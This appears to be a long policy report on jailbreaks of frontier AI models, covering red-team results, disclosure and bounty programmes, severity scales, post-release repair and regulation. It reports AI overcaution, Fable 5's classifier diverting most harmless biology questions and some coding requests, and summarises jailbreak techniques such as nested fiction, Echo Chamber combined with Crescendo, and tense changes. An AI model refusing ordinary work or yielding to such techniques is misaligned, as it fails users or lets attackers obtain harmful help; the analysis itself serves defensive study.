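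### Why Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and never adjusted them in response to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version of the test because they are more complex and expensive. The Institute's experts could read the safeguards' reasoning, study each refusal and try something different. The two teams therefore measured resistance to different kinds of attackers.

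OpenAI also had the chance to prepare for FAR.AI's kind of attack. Most of the attack's components were public, so OpenAI's training and automated searches had probably covered many of them. The timing also helped, because FAR.AI tested Sol after launch, when OpenAI had made the repairs that were still under way during the Institute's attacks on earlier versions.

GPT-5.5 had similar results. The Institute jailbroke it in six hours, while FAR.AI, using attacks it also ran on some earlier models, found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test can clearly identify a model with weak safeguards, such as Grok 4.5, but it cannot distinguish between models that all withstand known techniques.

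The tests suggest that someone who only recombines familiar tricks is likely to fail against Sol, and that an expert who can see how the safeguards work is likely to succeed. Neither test covers a skilled outsider who has plenty of time but can see only the model's replies. In the Nasr team's 2025 experiment, keeping the design of one defence secret stopped only a minority of attacks. If Sol is similar, a skilled outsider would need longer than the Institute did but would still have a good chance of succeeding.

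### GPT-6 Astra and later changes to Fable 5

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. At first, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public uses the same model with stronger restrictions. A universal jailbreak of the public version could give other users the abilities that OpenAI means to reserve for the testers.

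OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol. Before release, the company reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they still failed, and carried out new automated searches with its latest attack programs.

The detailed scores are more mixed than the summary. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its classifiers, gave safe answers to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests in the company's tests, up from 94.3% for Sol. On cybersecurity conversations based on real use, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol, at 97.0% compared with 98.3%, so its large gain in resisting cyber jailbreaks did not extend to more ordinary requests. By 7 October, Astra had been public for only 34 days, too short a time to say much about flaws that take months to find.

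OpenAI later added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 family. Any unrepaired flaw in the shared classifiers could therefore affect both generations, and an attacker who got past them on one model would have good reason to try the same method on the others.

Anthropic has also changed Fable 5 since its launch, when it called the model's safeguards stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false alarms. It updated the biology safeguards on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system then switched to a weaker model about 85% less often after a biology question. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cut false alarms in cybersecurity by 60%, partly by allowing searches for vulnerabilities.

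Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through, so these changes did not necessarily make Fable easier to jailbreak. But the thousands of hours of clean testing before June, and FAR.AI's clean result in July, were on stricter systems than the ones people use now.

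## How jailbreaks are reported and how long known ones keep working

Amazon told US officials about its Fable 5 finding within days of the model's release because it could phone them. Someone without such contacts may struggle to reach even the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, describe obstacles at nearly every step from finding a jailbreak to publishing it.

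### Reaching the developer

By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite way to report a jailbreak in August 2026.

| Developer and subject | Way to report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Open programme | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the finder coordinates publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme | The finder must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
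| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty programme | The same |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Its security reporting excludes jailbreaks |

Google and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover problems such as theft of company data and break-ins to other users' accounts. Someone who can get a chatbot to explain how to build a chemical weapon may therefore have nowhere to report it.

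Google does not think a disclosure programme is the right solution, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The adversarial suffix gives this some support, since blocking one string left thousands of others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports them, though the repair also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A developer also has more reason to want a report early if the repair will take a long time.

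Barton-Cooper's report to xAI in October 2025 included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. When he wrote about it the following August, he had received only the automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents a danger, people harmed by its product could later use that record to prove negligence. This fear would explain the lack of a reply, but so would having too few staff to handle reports.

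People who look for jailbreaks also face legal risks. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' terms of use, and a company's promise not to take legal action against security researchers may not protect them if its reporting programme excludes jailbreaks.

Knowing people at a developer helps a researcher get a hearing, but it doesn't ensure that a jailbreak gets fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and he has contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper write that these developers listen to him but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

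### What confidentiality protects

Developers have a good reason to ask people who find a jailbreak to keep it secret until it is fixed. Anyone who reads a working prompt can use it immediately, whereas turning a description of an ordinary software flaw into an attack often takes further work. A confidentiality agreement also lets a developer tell testers how its safeguards work, as Anthropic did in its first bounty, without making that information public.

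These reasons for secrecy weaken once the developer has fixed the flaw, but Anthropic's agreement still applies, and OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. A fixed jailbreak can still be dangerous if it works on another company's model, so it may still be sensible to keep the exact prompt secret, but that does not justify hiding that somebody found a jailbreak.

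The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company is allowed to warn others. Confidentiality may therefore do the most harm when a jailbreak works on many companies' models, because the other companies need the warning too.

Anthropic's open cyber programme shows that a developer can accept reports on easier terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the easier terms to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the government order on Fable 5. A jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons is hardly less serious than one for hacking, so a difference in danger would not explain them.

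Some capable testers may be avoiding bounty programs. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to keep quiet even if OpenAI rejected their findings, and that they could not appeal. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

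### Two jailbreaks and many companies

A finder can also report a jailbreak to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which since 1988 has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to the affected companies and published notices about them. On 25 April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two jailbreaks from different finders. One placed a fictional scenario inside another, and the other began by asking the model how it should not answer. Each worked on products from several companies with almost the same wording.

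| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Company statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | No |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | No |
| X | 8 April | 17 | No |

The people who found the jailbreaks must have had at least one of them by 6 March, so its disclosure lag was at least 50 days. X learned of the jailbreaks 33 days after the first companies did and had about a third as much time to respond before publication. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date on which anyone told Microsoft.

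DeepSeek replied that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It said its model had made up the internal details it appeared to reveal, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The company's entry is marked "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, although DeepSeek is on the notice's list of affected products. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as a vulnerability.

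The CERT Coordination Center also writes that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with the company entries, which contain only one statement, from DeepSeek. The dates show when most of the companies learned of the problem, but not whether or when each one fixed its product.

### When to publish

Advocates of early publication usually argue that it puts pressure on developers. In 2023 the companies had only a few days' warning of the adversarial suffix, and by August they had blocked the published examples. A private report puts no pressure on a company that does not answer it.

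Publishing a jailbreak also warns users, but this is a weaker reason to publish than it is for most software flaws. Someone who learns of a flaw in their web browser can update it or stop using it. The people endangered by a jailbreak are often the potential victims of a chatbot user rather than users themselves, and they can do little with a warning. Businesses are an exception. Kumari points out in *Explained* that a jailbreak can do more damage when a model has access to company records or software tools, and a business that knows about the jailbreak can restrict that access.

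The argument for delaying publication is that criminals can also use published jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took the ten-minute attack from published work, which shows how much time publication can save an attacker.

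Delaying publication of a jailbreak does some good if the developer uses the time to fix it. If the developer ignores the report, a longer delay leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds the same jailbreak. Delay achieves less for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

A finder can reduce the conflict by disclosing that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects and when the developer heard about it, while withholding the prompt. Barton-Cooper did this with the xAI jailbreak. A general description may still help a skilled attacker, but far less than a prompt that anyone can copy. However, readers have to take the finder's word for it, and the developer can dismiss the claim as exaggerated. An independent body that had seen the evidence could settle such disputes.

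### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a body to handle jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, check who submitted them, and grade each jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then tell all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty, from a fund supported by the developers, and help the finder publish. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

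A clearing house for jailbreaks would have a record of when it received each report and when each developer fixed the problem. It could publish those dates without publishing the prompts, and they would be especially useful for measuring the lags discussed here.

In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to publish their grading rules and preferably allow appeals to an independent expert. They say reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm, and companies should routinely share data on jailbreaks and fixes.

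Some channels for reporting and sharing AI flaws already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Developers can also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so information shared there does not automatically reach DeepSeek, Mistral AI or SpaceXAI, which all had products on CERT/CC's list in April 2025.

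That case also suggests a limit to what a clearing house could do. CERT/CC notified the companies and published on its own schedule, but its notice contains no statement from six of the seven companies it lists as notified. A new body would have the same difficulty unless developers agreed to its deadlines or a law imposed them. It would also hold working prompts for several companies' models, which could attract thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not discuss this danger in their proposal. Deleting the prompts once the affected companies have tested their repairs would reduce it.

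### How serious is a jailbreak?

The proposal's common scale for grading reports has advanced further than its other parts. Developers now mostly grade reports by private rules, so a finding that one company considers urgent may barely interest another. They also have a motive to grade leniently, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale that November. Both resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives software flaws a score from 0 to 10. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's scale in detail and notes how similar it is to Anthropic's.

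| What the rater judges | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0, scored 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain: 0 ends the scoring, 4 means expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts | Capability gain: 0 for no advantage, 3 for abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack it works for | Breadth: 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
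| How little human effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization: higher if the model does more of the work | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can run it with little effort |
| How easily an attacker can get the technique | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted finder keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |
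| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak had exposed a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not fix the problem soon.

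The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the other two as likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Kumari says the Forum also plans to try the scale on different jailbreaks.

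In an invented example of how the ratings work, a specialist with privileged access spends months finding a prompt that gets a model to discover software flaws and, separately, to write malware. The model does both as well as it could without safeguards, and better than any public tool. The specialist tells only the developer. Using the prompt takes some skill because the model sometimes needs correcting.

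On the Forum's scale, the capability gain is 3 because the safeguards no longer restrict the model. The scope is also 3 because discovering flaws and writing malware are unrelated tasks. Ease of discovery is 0. Ease of deployment is between the extremes, so raters might choose either 1 or 2. The table uses 1 and follows the jailbreak through two later events.

| Event | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery |
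|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist reports it privately | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone posts it online with a program that makes the corrections | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A free model without safeguards can do the same work | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the second event, the jailbreak resembles one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this example and reports that Anthropic rated it CJS-4. After the third event, the jailbreak's rating under Anthropic's rules falls to CJS-0, although the prompt is still public and still works.

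Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have given attackers something new. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Rating a jailbreak lower when other models offer the same help makes sense if the purpose is to measure what an attacker gains. But it also means that a company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards can lower the ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. Getting the same help from a better-protected model becomes less of an advantage, so its developer has less reason to hurry a repair. The weak model's own jailbreaks may get low ratings too, once several models offer the same help.

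The rule also favours Anthropic's position in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic had found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so by its own test results the bypass would have scored zero. The rule may still be right, but Anthropic wrote it soon after a dispute in which it would have helped the company. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes the broader point that people may not trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest too.

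Resilient Cyber also warns against using any such score alone. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped setting repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The same prompt is a different problem in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems. Both jailbreak scales rate the technique, so businesses have to account for what their own model can reach. The scales also cover only cyberattacks, so someone who finds a jailbreak for biological weapons still has no equivalent scale to cite.

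### Old techniques on new models

Jailbreaks can keep working after they are published. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* reports that xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and that the security firm NeuralTrust jailbroke it two days later. The firm used two techniques that were already public, so the two-day lag does not show how quickly a new flaw can be found. NeuralTrust's own technique, Echo Chamber, steers a conversation towards a harmful answer without naming anything dangerous, and had been public since 23 June. The other, Crescendo, works gradually over a conversation. Russinovich and colleagues described it in April 2024, more than 14 months before Grok 4 came out.

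The researchers asked for instructions for making a firebomb. Echo Chamber alone did not get them, but adding Crescendo did in two more turns. The combination succeeded in 67% of attempts at that request, 50% at one about making methamphetamine and 30% at one about toxic substances. Three requests are too few to show that the combination is a universal jailbreak, but the results show that xAI's safeguards did not reliably stop it.

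xAI had only 16 days to test Echo Chamber before the launch, but well over a year to test Crescendo. The result does not show that it neglected to. xAI may have tested Crescendo and found that it failed without the other technique, or found that it worked and released the model anyway, as OpenAI did with two known jailbreaks of GPT-4. NeuralTrust's experience with the firebomb request also shows why rerunning old attacks one at a time may not be enough. A model can resist a technique on its own and give in when an attacker combines it with another.

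0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue against new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on the day of release, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. These are the company's own counts, and it sells a scanner that performs such tests. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or explain how harmful an answer had to be to count, so readers cannot work out success rates or severity from these figures.

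A fall from 130 to 11 probably reflects a real improvement but may overstate its size. A catalogue of jailbreaks found on earlier models will tend to work best against those models, as OpenAI's fixed test sets do. Hall also says the suspension cut the testing short, and he expected the count to rise. He blames the suspension on a jailbreak that a well-known hacker had published, but Anthropic and Axios's sources point to Amazon's report, so his account of it calls for caution.

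The 11 jailbreaks are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July, because they may all have been narrow and Anthropic had added a classifier in the meantime. Alongside its results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard that defines the attacks a leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the techniques that break a model below this standard as already publicly documented and blocked by other developers.

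Testing a new model against published jailbreaks mostly takes a good catalogue, some computing time and a willingness to try combinations. Finding an unknown flaw requires somebody to think of a new kind of attack, and no fixed budget guarantees that they will. A long delay before such a flaw is found may therefore be nobody's fault, but if a model is vulnerable to a published technique at launch, the developer either did not check or decided to accept the risk.

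Confidentiality makes this distinction less clear, because a jailbreak can be well known at one company and unknown at another. If a bounty participant shows Anthropic a method that also works on Gemini and never gets permission to tell Google, Anthropic can test its later models against the method, but Google's testers would have to discover it themselves.

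## Testing, monitoring and repair after release

OpenAI and Anthropic expect people to find jailbreaks that testing missed, so they also try to limit the damage these cause and to fix them quickly. The evidence is much better for some of these efforts than for others.

### Limiting access and watching for misuse

Both companies reserve their models' most dangerous abilities for people they have vetted. In OpenAI's programme for security specialists, members verify their identity and must turn on extra account protection to keep using the most capable models. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks their riskiest requests.

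Staged access, in which only trusted users get the less restricted version of a model, reduces the number of people who can easily misuse an ability, as long as the public version's safeguards hold. It also slows the discovery of flaws in the less restricted version, because fewer people use it. Trusted users have little reason to attack the model, so a few months without problems are weak evidence of how it would fare in public.

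OpenAI also plans to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 for as long as the public uses it, so it can try methods that did not exist at launch. The company's main published result on jailbreaks of that model predates the launch. In August 2026 OpenAI added a description of GPT-Red, an attacking model that improves by practising against a defending one. OpenAI considers GPT-Red strongest at prompt injection. In the published tests GPT-Red controlled only one message, so those tests could not reveal jailbreaks that develop over a conversation.

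Besides the classifiers that block individual answers, OpenAI runs slower checks that look for patterns in an account's activity, such as repeated attempts to link several exploits. It may then restrict the account, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse more borderline requests when a user looks high-risk.

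Monitoring should work best against people who develop a jailbreak on the product itself, because they usually fail many times first and each failure can draw attention. It is weaker against someone who copies a finished jailbreak or develops one on a downloaded model, as the researchers did in July 2023. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material, a higher share than for cyber material. That figure does not measure how many real attackers the monitors stop.

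Investigators also need records. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. It says this policy has real drawbacks with customers but allows it to study jailbreaks. When staff learn of a new technique, they can search those records for earlier uses. If somebody had used a jailbreak privately for 239 days, the age of ChatGPT when the suffix appeared, a 30-day archive would cover about an eighth of that time.

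### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that developers can defend against more than the exact prompts they have seen. The researchers tested six published types of attack, including ciphers, gradual conversations and very long prompts, on three models. A separate classifier screened the prompts for each model. The researchers assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak only after the user had received the answer, and they gave the defence one or a few successful examples of each type.

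One example is very little to train on, so the researchers had a language model summarise the jailbreak and write imitations of it for other harmful requests. They generated up to 1,000 imitations for each type of attack and compared five ways of using them. Retraining the classifier on the original examples, the imitations and a set of harmless conversations worked best.

With one example of each type of attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same attacks on new requests by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants, such as Morse code in place of another cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Another method, which had a model write text-matching rules, also worked well on the same attacks but lost much more of its effect on variants. Retraining without the imitations left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when the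 researchers used all 1,000 imitations.

Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, but this part of the test was easy. The messages came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations stripped of inappropriate content, so they probably included few borderline requests, which a classifier is most likely to misjudge. Peng and colleagues add that the classifier may have benefited from training on messages from the same collection.

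The attacks were also easier to stop than real ones might be, because the researchers chose them in advance. They acknowledge that attackers who knew how the repair worked might design new attacks around it. Rapid response also requires the developer to notice a jailbreak before criminals have done much with it. If a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, the repair comes too late. Rapid response suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, which is how OpenAI expects serious cyber and biological attacks to happen.

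Anthropic used the same approach in practice when it repaired Fable 5 in June 2026. Its new classifier was over 99% successful against the reported technique, which is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result for repeated attacks. Anthropic gave no figure for variants, against which Peng and colleagues' repairs were weaker.

Anthropic's classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, a side effect that hardly appeared in the 2024 experiment. This is probably because a jailbreak that resembles ordinary use is harder to block without also blocking harmless requests. Few people write innocent questions in Morse code, so a developer can block encoded messages without annoying many users. But programmers often ask models to fix code, and a classifier that catches harmful requests disguised as this work will catch some harmless ones too.

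Anthropic has since promised to start work on temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It will also give new safeguards to the US government for independent testing, which could supply the missing evidence on variants.

### The cost of a wide safety margin

A wide safety margin guards against unknown jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Many of the people affected were asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The change eliminated roughly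 85% of switches to the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and ambiguous research questions. If it does, the eliminated switches were probably unnecessary.

Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier, instead of using the wide margin, would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. People with no interest in biology could use the model during that time. But the company has not published how many jailbreaks the margin stopped, so outsiders have almost no evidence of its benefit, though they can see many of its drawbacks. Even after the change, Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

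### Retesting older models

A new jailbreak technique may also work on older models. OpenAI's published regression tests check that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work on Astra. They do not show whether a jailbreak discovered on Astra would also work on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers have good reason to check whether a jailbreak found in one model also works on others. Changing the tense of a request, for example, worked on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. Older models can also remain part of newer products. At its relaunch, Fable 5 passed blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which had many more known jailbreaks than Fable 5 by 0DIN's count.

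Retesting should take little work, because the developer already has the prompt and could generate variants as Peng and colleagues did. Repair may take more. OpenAI can use some classifiers for several models, but it has to train a separate classifier for each model if the classifier reads the model's internal activity. There is little public evidence that developers routinely retest their older models.

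### Models that developers cannot repair

All these measures require the developer to control access to the model. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot see their conversations, ban them or make them install a better classifier. Users can also discard any classifier that comes with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing, so an attacker may not need a jailbreak.

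The two kinds of release therefore call for different tests. The developer of a hosted model needs to know whether the safeguards will hold long enough for it to notice an attack and respond. Before launch, it could have a tester use a jailbreak that the response team has never seen, then measure how long detection and repair take.

Good scores on jailbreak tests are much less reassuring for an open-weight model. The developer should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and should measure what the model can do without them, including after further training on dangerous subjects. If the results are unacceptable, the only reliable remedy is not to release the weights.

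A developer could also host a model for some months before releasing its parameters, which would give the public time to find flaws. The seven flaws from 2023 and 2024 described earlier all became public within a year of the affected model's release. But the developer would have to build any repairs into the parameters, and a determined user might still undo them with more training.

Open weights have benefits too. Outside researchers needed them to find the adversarial suffix, and Peng and colleagues built their best defence on Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier from Meta. Releasing a model also adds less danger if people can already download an equally capable one. These are good reasons to release models with modest abilities, but they don't help the developer correct a mistake.

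### Legal duties in December 2026

None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires a developer to prove that its model resists jailbreaks before release.

| Rule | Binding on developers? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Adversarial testing and risk reduction for the most capable general-purpose models; reports of serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards, as a way of complying with the Act |
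| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A public safety framework, a report on each new model and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports |

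The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in another way. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but remains subject to the Act. The Act exempts some open-weight models from certain duties, but not the most capable ones. Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to wait for a regulator's approval.

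The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The tests do not measure how well the models' safeguards hold. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Separately, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements that also cover biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

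The voluntary system may be stricter in practice than it looks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it sets up a government-managed review period. Ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls against Fable 5, so a developer that declines to cooperate cannot assume that the government will take no action against it.

Six companies signed the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The published milestones focus on models that act in unexpected ways and do not include a test for jailbreaks. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports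 that the accord is voluntary and quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

State laws are binding, unlike the accord, but the best-known ones rely more on disclosure than on audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. A November note by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), mentions newer California laws and state rules on outside evaluation, some of which a federal law could override.

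### A condition of release or continuing oversight

Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release, but they give it different powers.

| Proposal | Who would test the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |
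| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government decision, but without binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The first three descriptions come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of the five was law in early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

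Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, thinks the government should examine powerful models before anyone can use them. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has also asked for compulsory evaluations before release. Testing before release also lets a regulator delay a launch without taking a product away from people who already rely on it.

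A compulsory test needs a passing standard, however, and a ban on releasing any model with a known universal jailbreak would be unworkable. Such a ban could have prevented the release of every system the UK AI Security Institute tested over two years. It would have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol but allowed the release of Fable 5. A workable standard would have to specify how much effort a jailbreak must take, or which abilities it must not unlock.

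Time is another difficulty. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days for its review, which can be extended by another 30, and generally allows release if the review runs over. At least five of the seven flaws from 2023 and 2024 became public more than 60 days after release, whichever release date is used.

Approval also applies to a particular version of a product, and developers keep changing their safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers in July and August. Requiring a new review for every change would delay repairs, but if no changes were reviewed, the approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. Gottheimer's bill requires another review after "substantial modifications", so regulators would have to decide whether a new classifier counts.

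Such problems are a reason to continue oversight after release. Anthropic's draft bill would require regular outside reviews of each developer and its models, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. But the bill would let a judge block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under those rules, the government would have had to persuade a judge before suspending Fable 5, which would have been in Anthropic's interest. The threshold could also prevent officials from acting on a serious jailbreak until they had strong evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

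Some opponents of compulsory approval still want testing. Senator Mark Warner responded to the June order by supporting voluntary partnerships between developers and the NSA, according to King & Spalding. Voluntary testing doesn't give officials a veto over new products, but developers with weak safeguards have the least reason to volunteer.

For hosted models, a limited test before release followed by regular checks is the better arrangement. A compulsory test could screen out models that fail against published attacks, as Grok 4.5 did in July 2026, but a pass should not be treated as certification. After release, regulators could check how quickly developers detect and repair new jailbreaks. Open-weight models need a stricter test before release of what they can do without safeguards, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.
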